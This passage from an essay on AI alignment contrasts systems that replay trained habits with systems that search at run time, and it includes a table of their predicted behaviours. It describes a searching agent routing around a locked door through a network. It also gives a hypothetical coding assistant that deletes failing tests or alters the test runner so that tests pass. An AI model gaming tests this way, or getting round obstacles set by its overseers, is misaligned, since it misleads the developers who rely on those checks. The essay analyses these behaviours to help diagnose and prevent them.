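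This is a good answer to people who dismiss a danger because of a label, but two systems with the same results so far may have different results tomorrow. Someone who cares about outcomes has to predict them, and Yudkowsky himself treats optimization as an aid to prediction. The LessWrong wiki page *Optimization*, which he edited in May 2026, compares the chess program Stockfish with a ball on a rugged mountain. It is easier to predict that Stockfish will beat us than to predict its next move. For the ball, it is better to work out which way it will roll from each point, because this shows where it will get stuck in a pit. If we assumed that the ball was looking for a fast way to the bottom, we would wrongly expect it to avoid the pit.

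The table lists some predictions for a system that applies stored responses and for one that searches when people use it. These are tendencies, and many systems do some of both.

| Change | Stored responses | Search at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances change | the system responds as before, which may no longer work | it finds a new option if its model covers the change |
| Something blocks the usual option | it fails, unless selection prepared it for that obstacle | it tries other options, perhaps including ones nobody expected |
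| People want a different result | they must retrain or replace the system | they can change the objective, if they can find it |
| The system gets more time to compute | it gives much the same answers | it finds options with higher scores, including more that exploit errors in the score |

How a system responds to obstacles is especially important for safety. *Agents are dangerous*, an introduction to the concerns of agent foundations research, argues that a system with general search is limited only by its world model in where it can optimize. If such a system encounters a locked door and knows about computer networks, it may look for a way to open the door through the network. The page adds that it is very unclear how far this applies to systems that only approximate the structure of an agent.

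The distinction sometimes makes no practical difference. As long as the rules of noughts and crosses stay the same, a player doesn't need to know whether the opponent is a complete table of moves or a search program. The distinction is also less clear for language models, because a user can often redirect one with a sentence, whether or not it searches. But it matters for most AI systems, because nobody can check every situation in advance and developers have to decide what to change when something goes wrong.

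Suppose a coding assistant deletes a test that its program failed. Training may have rewarded such deletions and made them a habit, or the assistant may have compared several ways to obey the instruction "make all the tests pass" and found that deletion was the easiest. To help distinguish these explanations, a developer could make the test files read-only. An assistant acting from habit would probably try to delete the test, fail, and then stop or go back to repairing its program. One that searches for ways to make the tests pass might alter the program that runs them, even if it had never done so before. The experiment would not be conclusive, because training might have included read-only files and rewarded this workaround too, so the developer should also check the training records.

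If deletion is a habit, the developer should change what training rewards. If it results from a search, a better instruction may be enough, while penalizing only deletions might just lead the assistant to another loophole. If the damage occurs because a customer installs the code without reading it, a human reviewer may help more than any change to the assistant. Read-only test files would prevent the deletions in all three cases, so the developer can introduce them before finding the cause.
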